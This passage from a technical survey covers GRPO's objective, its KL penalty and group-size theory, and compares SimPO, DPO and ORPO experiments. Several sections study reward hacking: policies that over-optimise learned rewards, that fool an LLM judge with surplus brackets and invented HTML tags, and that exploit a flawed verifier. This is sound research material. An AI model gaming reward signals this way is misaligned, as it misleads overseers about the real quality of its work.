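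To find the stationary policies, Vojnovic and Yun set the derivative of the objective to zero for every answer, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Let $a(y)$ be the average advantage of answer $y$ in groups that the policy itself samples. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the result simplifies to

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

The standard objective multiplies an answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the result. Under GRPO, the multiplier depends on how the answer compares with the policy's other answers. An answer whose average advantage exceeds $\beta$ keeps gaining probability until it makes up so much of each group that its average advantage no longer exceeds $\beta$.

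### Two answers and a slight preference

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives A 10% of the time. Let $\beta = 0.04$, the value that DeepSeek used and that was Hugging Face's default when Vojnovic and Yun wrote their paper.

Consider groups of two in which A gets the higher reward in 52.5% of its comparisons with B. Write $\gamma = 0.525 - 0.475 = 0.05$ for the margin. The stationary probability of A is then

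$$\pi(A) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma} + \sqrt{\Big(1 - \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^2 + 4\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\right)$$

With $\beta/\gamma = 0.8$, this is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.40$. This value satisfies the fixed-point equation. When the policy gives A 40% of the time, A is paired with B in 60% of its groups, so A's average advantage is $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$, and $0.1/(1 - 0.03/0.04) = 0.4$.

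This example holds only if every comparison gets a new, uncertain judgement, as if a different person decided each time. A reward model that has learned that 52.5% of people prefer A instead gives A a score 0.1 higher than B's, so A wins every comparison. The margin $\gamma$ is then 1, and A's probability rises to 0.96.

In very large groups with fixed scores, the formula is

$$\pi(A) = \frac{1 + 2\beta^2 \pi_{\text{ref}}(A) + \sqrt{1 + 4\beta^2 \pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\,(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(A))}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

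which gives 0.999. The scores do not appear in it. Any difference in A's favour, however small, has the same result, and only an exact tie leaves the policy at the reference.

Applying these formulas to preferences of different strengths, and comparing them with the optimum of the standard objective under Bradley-Terry scores, gives the following probabilities of A:

| People who prefer A | Standard optimum | GRPO, groups of two, new judgement each time | GRPO, groups of two, fixed scores | GRPO, very large groups, fixed scores |
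|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 52.5% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 60% | >0.999 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 99% | >0.999 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Standard training also suppresses minority preferences at this value of $\beta$. If 40% of people prefer B, it almost eliminates B, while GRPO with new judgements still produces B 18% of the time. But a developer using the standard objective can keep B by raising $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the standard optimum gives A a probability of 0.11 when 52.5% of people prefer it and 0.92 when 99% do. GRPO with fixed scores and very large groups gives A a probability of 0.59 in both cases, and no value of $\beta$ makes this probability depend on the size of the majority.

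Vojnovic and Yun attribute this to a penalty that weakens as the policy gives the less popular answer less often. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. If the two scores differ by 1, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 when the policy gives each answer half the time to 0.1 when it gives A 99% of the time.

These figures describe an endpoint for an idealised policy that can set the probabilities for each prompt freely. A short training run may stop long before reaching it. With more than two answers, the relative spacing of the scores matters again. Vojnovic and Yun also apply the penalty to whole answers, whereas GRPO applies it token by token. The two methods are equivalent for a one-token answer, such as a choice between two options, but not for a longer answer, such as an essay.

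### Changes that restore the standard optimum

Restoring the standard optimum takes two changes. The first is to multiply the penalty by the probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. This ratio equals 1 at the moment of sampling, so the penalty keeps its value, but its gradient becomes that of the standard KL divergence. The second is to stop dividing by the standard deviation.

Neither change alone gives the standard optimum. In the earlier example of a 52.5% preference, with fixed scores, very large groups and $\beta = 0.04$, correcting only the penalty raises A's probability from 0.999 to 1, while removing only the division lowers it to 0.66. Making both changes gives 0.58, the standard optimum. In smaller groups the reward counts for slightly less, because subtracting the full group mean multiplies it by $(G-1)/G$. With eight answers, this is equivalent to increasing $\beta$ by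 a seventh.

Including the penalty in the reward, as PPO does, also gives the right gradient. Ahmadian and colleagues' version of RLOO does this and does not divide by the standard deviation, so its optimum is already the standard one. Dr. GRPO keeps the reversed gradient if a developer adds GRPO's usual penalty. Without a penalty, as in many recent runs, the stationary policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer.

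### How close the group mean comes to the true value

The theorems so far concern the average update. Zhou and colleagues studied the noise around it, at first for a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean of the other answers' rewards and does nothing else. They prove that its gradient is a *U-statistic*, an average of the same symmetric function over every pair of samples. With $s_i = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the gradient for one question is the average over all pairs of

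$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$$

Each pair of answers raises the probability of the better one and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the difference in reward. A group of eight answers has 28 pairs. If two answers are right and six are wrong, 12 pairs contribute and the other 16 have no effect because their rewards are equal.

This form is useful because a U-statistic can be split into uncorrelated parts, as statisticians have known since 1948. Here the parts are the true gradient, the noise that would remain even if the baseline were the policy's true expected reward for the question, and a remainder from interactions between pairs. The remainder is small because an error in the baseline affects the estimate only through its product with the average of the $s_i$, which is close to zero.

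Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact mean squared error for an update that uses $B$ questions with $G$ answers each:

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between questions, $c_2$ measures the noise from sampling answers when the baseline is exact, and $c_3$ measures the interactions between pairs. An algorithm with access to the true expected rewards would have the same first two terms and no third. Zhou and colleagues gave a less exact version, which specified only the order of the last term, $1/(BG^2)$.

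Gong and colleagues estimated that $c_3$ was between 0.91 and 1.01 times $c_2$ on five reasoning tasks. Using the group mean therefore increases the noise from sampling answers by a fraction of roughly $1/(G-1)$, which is about 14% for a group of eight and 1.6% for a group of 64. This makes the limit a fair guide even for small groups. Zhou and colleagues' own measurements on simple arithmetic agree, with GRPO's error at eight answers close to that of an exact baseline.

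The exact baseline in this comparison is a single number per question. PPO's value model makes a new prediction at every token, and an accurate value model could reduce the noise further, so the theorem does not show that GRPO matches PPO with a perfect value model. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in large groups, no baseline that depends only on the question does better than the group mean. That proof assumes that the squared size of an answer's gradient is uncorrelated with its reward among answers to the same question. The assumption would fail if wrong answers to a question tended to be longer than right ones, since longer answers usually have larger gradients.

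The noise result assumes only that rewards are bounded, so it applies to scores from a reward model as well as to automatic checks. But it covers only sampling noise. If the reward model's scores don't match people's preferences, a larger group makes the gradient estimate more precise but doesn't correct the mismatch.

Zhou and colleagues rely on a stronger assumption, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, to show that accurate gradients lead to a good final policy. The condition allows the gradient to be small only where the policy is nearly optimal. That is less plausible for hard questions. A policy that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is far from optimal, but its gradient is tiny because right answers are so rare. The Llama model failed all 64 attempts on 4% of the Big-Math problems. If the condition holds and the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/n$, the policy's shortfall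 after $n$ updates is guaranteed to shrink at the same rate. This guarantee is therefore most believable when every question is within the model's reach.

### How many answers to sample

The error formula also leads to a rule for choosing $G$. Suppose the total number of answers per update, $N = BG$, is fixed. A larger group then means fewer questions. In terms of $N$, the error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G-1}\right)$$

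The first term grows with $G$ and the last shrinks. The sum is lowest at $G^* = 1 + \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$. Zhou and colleagues' earlier rule lacked the 1. Adding it makes little difference for large groups, but it raises the optimal group size from 2.6 to 3.6 on the easiest task that Gong and colleagues measured.

Their estimates of the constants, taken at training step 150, make it possible to work out what a poor choice of $G$ costs:

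| Task | $c_3/c_1$ | Best group size | Extra error with 8 answers | Extra error with 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting between number bases | 7 | 4 | 19% | 420% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 | 1% | 133% |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 | under 1% | 87% |
| GSM8K school arithmetic | 291 | 18 | 4% | 10% |
| DAPO's competition mathematics | 507 | 24 | 6% | 4% |

On the two established mathematics datasets, sampling between 8 and 64 answers per question gives an error within 10% of the lowest possible. On the synthetic tasks, the true gradients vary more between questions relative to the other noise, so sampling 64 answers to each of a few questions is an inefficient use of the budget. The figures are approximate because Gong and colleagues used only the parameters in the last four blocks of each network.

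Zhou and colleagues call the best group size universal, meaning that it depends on the data and the model but not on the sampling budget or the length of training. They get this result by using the largest value each constant takes for any version of the policy. Gong and colleagues measured the constants during training and found that the best size changes as the policy improves, with the size that suits the first step tending to be too large later.

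Experiments can hardly detect the optimal group size. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 answers per update, five times for each group size. Groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the earliest, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, once per setting. The best group size was 64 with budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 answers, and 128 with 4,096. All 18 runs scored between 74.9% and 78.2%, and accuracy did not rise and fall smoothly as the group size grew. An error curve as flat as the one for GSM8K would produce results like these.

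Gong and colleagues' method adjusts the group size during training, periodically sampling extra answers to estimate the two constants. Because $c_1$ can be close to zero, a naive estimate of $c_3/c_1$ can become enormous, so the method penalises group sizes whose error it cannot estimate reliably. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged 45.1% over ten mathematics benchmarks, against 44.5% for the best fixed size, 64. Fixed groups of 16 and 32 averaged 44.2% and 41.4%. The theory does not explain why 32 did so much worse than both 16 and 64, so chance variation between runs is probably larger than the adaptive method's gain over 64. The results on smaller tasks are better evidence, with five runs each. The adaptive method generally had the highest accuracy throughout training on those tasks, though training took 7% to 10% longer.

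### Reused samples, clipping and other departures from the theory

Most of these proofs describe an update made with newly generated answers, as in DeepSeek's original GRPO run. Qwen and MiniMax instead made several updates on the same answers.

Correcting fully for the policy's change between updates would mean multiplying the probability ratios of all tokens up to the current one, but this product is too unstable to use. Over 1,000 tokens, it is about 21,000 if each ratio is 1.01 and 0.00004 if each is 0.99. GRPO uses only each token's own ratio, which is much less noisy but biased. Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound on the squared bias that grows with the square of both the learning rate and the number of updates per batch. Going from 4 updates to 16 at the same learning rate raises the bound 16-fold.

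The size of the bound has little practical use, though. It assumes that no token's probability ever falls below some constant $\epsilon$, and it grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, or $1/\epsilon^3$ for the part from the KL penalty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\epsilon$ can be at most 0.00001.

None of the proofs includes clipping. This omission matters little for stationary policies, because the old and new policies are the same there and clipping has no effect. But clipping can change the path training takes and the policy a finite run reaches, so the theorems cannot settle the disagreement between Qwen and MiniMax over how many tokens to clip.

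Zhou and colleagues extend the arcsine result to training with reused samples and a KL penalty, provided that every question's success rate stays away from 0 and 1. Their theorem uses the standard direction for the penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, whereas Vojnovic and Yun derive the reverse. Vojnovic and Yun are right about GRPO as DeepSeek defined it, because differentiating $q - \log q - 1$ on fixed samples leads to the reversed divergence.

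The arcsine theorem describes a version of GRPO that divides by each group's standard deviation but not by answer length. The original GRPO also divides by length, so the derivation no longer holds: the average update depends on how long the right and wrong answers are as well as on how often each occurs. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's gives every question in the batch the same factor, so in large batches the objective is again the plain success rate. DAPO's dynamic sampling does not change the relative weights of the questions, because the groups it discards would have contributed nothing.

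## What the reference policy guards against

A reward model has errors, and a policy trained to maximise its scores will exploit them. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, the policy learns to write longer and longer ones. The scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large reward model stand in for human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then used PPO, with no KL penalty, to train a policy on a smaller model's scores. The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, it followed the curve

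$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$. The policy has therefore lost its whole gain by the time its KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what it was at the peak. Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better results, but a larger policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

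### What the penalty guarantees

The KL penalty limits how far the best policy can drift from the reference policy. The reference policy has zero penalty, so the best policy's average reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference policy's average reward. The best policy's KL divergence is therefore at most its gain in average reward divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, if the best policy gains one point of average reward, its divergence is at most 20.

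This limit does not rule out bad answers. Suppose the reference policy gives a nonsensical answer once in a billion samples, and the reward model gives all normal answers the same score and the nonsensical one two points more. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy gives the nonsensical answer about once in 45,000 samples. At $\beta = 0.1$ it does so about a third of the time, and without a penalty it does so every time.

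When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. The policy stopped drifting sooner, as if they had ended training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has a reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. They compared DPO, a version of SLiC with a reference policy, and IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two implied rewards. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, win rates generally rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, most runs reached their highest win rate within the first quarter of a single pass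 through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest from the reference policy, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, trace DPO's weakness to the fact that many preference datasets have only one label per pair. On such data, DPO's loss keeps falling however large the gap grows, so the reference policy has no influence on where training would end, whatever the value of $\beta$. IPO's loss is lowest at a finite gap measured from the reference policy, so the reference does affect where training ends. In practice DPO's results also reflect the reference policy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to constraints such as early stopping.

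### SimPO as maximum-entropy learning

Hu and colleagues describe SimPO as DPO with a constant reference policy, plus a margin and length normalisation. A constant reference gives every possible answer the same probability. If there are $N$ possible answers, the KL divergence from it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log N - H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over its own answers. Penalising distance from a constant reference therefore means rewarding entropy, and this is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

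Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive SimPO from this objective in the same way that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO. With a weight $\alpha$ on the entropy, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Solving for the reward and cancelling $Z(x)$ leaves the loss $-\log \sigma(\alpha L(y_w) - \alpha L(y_l))$. Çağatan and Akgün add SimPO's length averaging and margin to this loss, but they say that neither follows from the derivation. The equivalence is exact only for the loss without these additions.

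The formula for $\pi^*$ contains no reference probability, so it no longer limits drift from the original model. The policy favours a fluent answer over gibberish only if the reward scores it higher, because two answers with the same score are equally likely, even if the original model would almost never have written the gibberish.

### Maximum-entropy training online

Çağatan and Akgün next tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in on-policy training. They trained the three sizes of Pythia on TL;DR with RLOO and a learned reward model. In the runs with a KL penalty, they subtracted $0.05\,(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each answer's reward. In the entropy runs, they added $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta / |y|$, trying six values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.5. They divided by length because longer answers would otherwise earn a larger bonus. GPT-4o-mini compared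 the trained models' summaries with reference summaries.

| Model size | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, learning rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | stable | over-optimised | stable |
| 2.8 billion | stable | over-optimised | over-optimised |
| 6.9 billion | stable | over-optimised | stable |

The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at half the lowest learning rate in the table. The entropy bonus does not explain the stable runs either, since the smallest model did about as well with $\alpha = 0$. The bonus shrank during that model's stable runs and grew during its over-optimised ones.

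With a well-tuned KL penalty, divergence from the reference policy rose early in training and then grew slowly, whereas with an entropy bonus it kept growing roughly linearly for the smallest and largest models. The middle model over-optimised severely at similar divergences, so the safe level of divergence may differ between models. In the entropy runs, the policy also changed more and more from one update to the next. Tightening PPO-style clipping from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent this on the middle model.

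Çağatan and Akgün explain the difference by what each term does once the policy has drifted. The KL penalty pulls the policy back, while the entropy bonus pushes it further out. For example, the policy might start to write an odd 50-token answer whose log-probability averages −3 per token under the policy and −6 under the reference policy. The KL penalty then takes $0.05 \times 150 = 7.5$ off the reward. An entropy bonus with $\alpha = 0.1$ adds 0.3, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary answer at −1 per token.

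As a check, they reversed the sign of the bonus so that it penalised entropy. The smallest model then trained stably at the higher learning rate with two of the six weights, but no weight worked for the middle model. The entropy bonus therefore seems to be one cause of the failure, but not the only one.

Each configuration ran only once, so chance may explain why the middle model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. The KL penalty was also weighted more heavily than the entropy bonus. On a 50-token answer, its weight of 0.05 on the total is equivalent to 2.5 on the per-token average, five times the largest entropy weight. But a stronger entropy bonus would probably not have helped, because it would have favoured odd answers even more.

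### Why SimPO can work offline

SimPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the policy cannot find and reinforce new answers that exploit the reward. Like *RainbowPO*, Çağatan and Akgün see the margin as a stand-in for the reference policy. During DPO training on the smallest Pythia model, the reference policy's log-probability gap between the two answers stayed in a narrow range, so a constant could approximate it. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the differences between pairs.

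This protection has limits. When Çağatan and Akgün trained the same model with SimPO at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which works well for DPO, it over-optimised at every margin from 0 to 2. The answers' log-probabilities fell sharply, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO did much better at $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

Hu and colleagues go further and say that training SimPO until it converges is never feasible. The form of the loss supports this claim. An average log-probability cannot exceed zero, so once the preferred answer is nearly certain, the loss can fall further only if the rejected answer becomes less likely. The loss keeps falling however unlikely the rejected answer becomes, and it does not depend on which other answers gain the lost probability. DPO has the same problem at convergence when each pair has one label. In practice, it matters how long each method can train before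 quality drops, and the Pythia runs suggest that SimPO has less room for error.

Meng and colleagues measured SimPO's KL divergence from the reference model on the base version of Mistral-7B and found it "reasonably small" even without a penalty. They credit a small learning rate, preference data that covers many subjects and tasks, and the ability of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. Raising $\beta$ reduced the divergence under both SimPO and DPO, but a smaller $\beta$ could give a better win rate on this model. They suspect that staying close to a weak reference policy has little value.

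Meng and colleagues measured drift on the preferred answers in held-out pairs, so they could miss drift in text that only the trained policy writes. The Pythia experiments support their point about the learning rate. The other two factors are plausible, since SimPO struggled with a small model and a narrow dataset, but no experiment has varied them separately. Meng and colleagues accept that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates, although they didn't see this happen with proper tuning.

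### GRPO with and without the penalty

The main reason to drop the penalty when rewards are verifiable, given in the Dr. GRPO paper, is that a rule stays accurate however far the policy moves. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) adds that the penalty slows training. It cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as having dropped the penalty, and the Kimi team as having kept it for stability.

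Their own experiments compare training with and without the penalty on Qwen2.5 models, using Dr. GRPO and three kinds of reward. The first was a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 nano's preferences on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano also judged the win rates. The other two rewards were for GSM8K arithmetic problems: a rule that checked the answer and its format, and a small language model that graded the answer given the correct one.

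| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model (win rate) | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule (accuracy) | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
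| Language-model judge (accuracy) | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and barely changed the larger model's. With the learned reward model, it added four to nine points, even though Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty does no more than early stopping. With the language-model judge, the larger policy's accuracy collapsed without a penalty. Policies trained this way learned to get undeserved rewards from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags.

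The last column shows that safeguards other than a reference policy are possible. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the gradient, which steers training towards weights where small changes barely affect the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this makes the policy less likely to settle on an exploitable error, because such errors tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. They acknowledge that it would not protect against an error that covers a broad region.

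The reference policy can also change during training. Ackermann and colleagues periodically replaced it with the current policy, which raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR from 62.2% to 78.1%. Lowering $\beta$ alone could not match this. Three of the four models they tried improved, and the fourth stayed about the same.

A penalty that is too weak offers little protection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used the same model size, dataset and gold reward model with $\beta = 0.01$, and Dr. GRPO finished with a win rate of only 21.0%. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. By then, the training reward model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own answers was close to the 50% expected from guessing. On AlpacaFarm,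 both models trained with Dr. GRPO ended up worse than before training.

Their remedy reduces the weight of any answer whose advantage would change sign after a small change to the reward model's final layer. This raised the win rate on TL;DR to 60.0%. At $\beta = 0.001$, however, the gold reward collapsed even with the remedy, so the remedy supplements the KL penalty but does not replace it.

Automatic checks can fail too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports GRPO runs with a flawed check. Before training, 56% of the answers it accepted were wrong. In these runs, training raised the acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

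A KL penalty would limit this kind of damage without fixing the check. When every accepted answer earns the same reward, the best policy under the penalty multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio of right to wrong accepted answers stays as it was under the reference policy. If that ratio were the same for every prompt, a policy that always passed the check would be right about 44% of the time, which is far better than 2.2% but still less than half.

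The same property can do harm when training would have improved the mix of answers. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with a weaker penalty reduced the share of wrong answers among the answers that passed the check. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

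## Experiments comparing reference-free losses with DPO

The case for dropping DPO's reference policy rests largely on experiments that Meng and colleagues published with SimPO in 2024. They compared SimPO with DPO, ORPO and six other losses on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which they fine-tuned on public chat data and then trained on UltraFeedback's existing preference pairs. The other two were the developers' instruction-tuned versions, which they trained on new pairs. To make these pairs, they had the model answer each UltraFeedback prompt five times and used a reward model to pick the best and worst answers, which brought the data closer to on-policy.

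### SimPO's lead in 2024

Language models judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions and, unlike AlpacaEval 2, does not correct its win rates for answer length. On MT-Bench, the judge rates answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and then on Arena-Hard, in percent:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
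|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.4 / 1.3 | 15.1 / 10.4 | 14.7 / 7.0 | 21.5 / 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 17.1 / 12.6 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 24.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6.2 / 3.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 12.2 / 10.8 | 22.0 / 23.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 26.0 / 22.3 | 40.3 / 32.6 | 28.5 / 25.8 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in every setting, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. These leads are roughly two to four times the uncertainty from using only 805 prompts. Meng and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the uncertainty from training is unknown. SimPO's 1.2-point lead on Arena-Hard with the instruction-tuned Llama is well within the margin of error.

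The methods scored almost the same on MT-Bench. On the base version of Mistral, SimPO scored 6.0 and DPO 5.9 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and both scored 7.3 when GPT-4 was the judge. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions and to rating each answer individually.

SimPO did not score highest in every comparison. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, CPO scored 22.6% on Arena-Hard and SimPO scored 21.0%, but the confidence intervals overlap and the CPO model's answers were about 50% longer.

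ORPO trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups. Poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason, at least for the base version of Mistral, because Meng and colleagues' ORPO run matched the 12.2% win rate, before length correction, that the ORPO paper had reported for its own Mistral-7B model.

The only human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO and submitted the result. In September 2024 it ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original model ranked 36th. They had also trained a DPO version, which scored 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2 against SimPO's 72.4%, and the two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard. However, they report submitting only the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena. The votes therefore show that people preferred the SimPO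 model to the original, but not whether they would have preferred it to the DPO model.

### The reference policy and the length averaging

SimPO's lead could come from the missing reference policy, the length averaging or the margin. Meng and colleagues also tried DPO with length averaging, and together with their test of SimPO without its margin, this comes close to isolating the reference policy. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates:

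| Loss | Reference policy | Averaging | Margin | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with averaging | yes | yes | no | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO without margin | no | yes | no | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5% | 32.1% |

The two middle rows differ only in the reference policy. Removing it lowered the score by 4.2 points on the base version and raised it by 9.2 on the instruction-tuned one. On the base version, averaging alone closes nearly all of the gap between DPO and SimPO, so a developer could have kept the reference policy with little loss in quality.

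Meng and colleagues attribute the different effects of averaging to differences in the data. UltraFeedback's original pairs have a strong length bias, which averaging counteracts. In the regenerated pairs, the preferred and rejected answers have similar lengths, so averaging has less to correct. That does not explain why averaging made DPO five points worse on the instruction-tuned version. A badly chosen $\beta$ might explain the drop, since DPO with averaging needs a much larger value than ordinary DPO.

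### Higher win rates and lost skills

After Meng and colleagues released their Llama models, users complained that the models had become worse at other tasks. The instruction-tuned Llama's scores fell after SimPO training, from 78.5% to 57.4% on GSM8K arithmetic and from 61.7% to 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The learning rate caused most of this. At half the rate, SimPO scored 77.0% on GSM8K, about twenty points higher, and 62.3% on MMLU, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 44.6% instead of 53.7%. With Gemma 2, all three learning rates that Meng and colleagues tried left both benchmark scores nearly intact.

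DPO lowered GSM8K scores about as much as SimPO did. In the original four setups, the instruction-tuned Llama's score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and to 50.7% with SimPO. ORPO kept it at 64.6% and raised the score on both base models, a strength that its low win rates don't reflect. Meng and colleagues attribute ORPO's GSM8K results to its imitation term. In a later version of the experiment, adding such a term to SimPO raised the Llama model's GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

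### Later tests by other groups

*Tulu 3* describes a search for the best preference loss, using UltraFeedback and an early 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. The checkpoint averaged 55.7 across a mixed set of benchmarks before preference training. Two SimPO runs lowered the average to 51.8 and 52.9, and one DPO run lowered it to 55.2. Six runs of DPO with length averaging scored from 46.8 to 57.3.

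This spread is far larger than the gap between SimPO and DPO. Reducing training from three passes through the data to one, with everything else fixed, raised the length-averaged version's score from 53.4 to 57.3. Its six runs averaged 54.1, less than the single ordinary DPO run, so its best score beat DPO's partly because it had six attempts. The developers still chose it for their final models, in effect adopting SimPO's averaging while keeping DPO's reference policy.

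Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tuned SimPO more thoroughly. They started from Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. Without using a judge to label the pairs, they took each preferred answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and each rejected answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter version. DPO raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, and SimPO raised it to 62.4.

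Most of that one-point difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO had originally done so well. DPO scored 36.1 there and SimPO 28.4. On the other ten benchmarks, DPO led by an average of 0.3 points. SimPO was slightly better at programming and on one reasoning test, and DPO at mathematics and knowledge. Geng and colleagues' choice of loss made little difference for skills with checkable answers.

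A test without a judge gave SimPO a small advantage. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained three models on UltraFeedback, five times per method. They then measured accuracy on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
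| DPO | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 60.6 ± 0.8 | 71.9 ± 0.6 |
| SimPO | 66.5 ± 0.6 | 60.9 ± 0.2 | 73.9 ± 1.4 |
| ORPO | 52.6 ± 1.7 | 51.2 ± 7.5 | 49.5 ± 6.2 |

SimPO's leads of 1.4 points on the DeepSeek model and 2.0 on Ministral are larger than variation between runs usually produces, but its lead of 0.3 on Qwen is not. Adding label smoothing, which treats 5% of the labels as wrong, gained SimPO another 2.6 points on Ministral, more than dropping the reference policy did.

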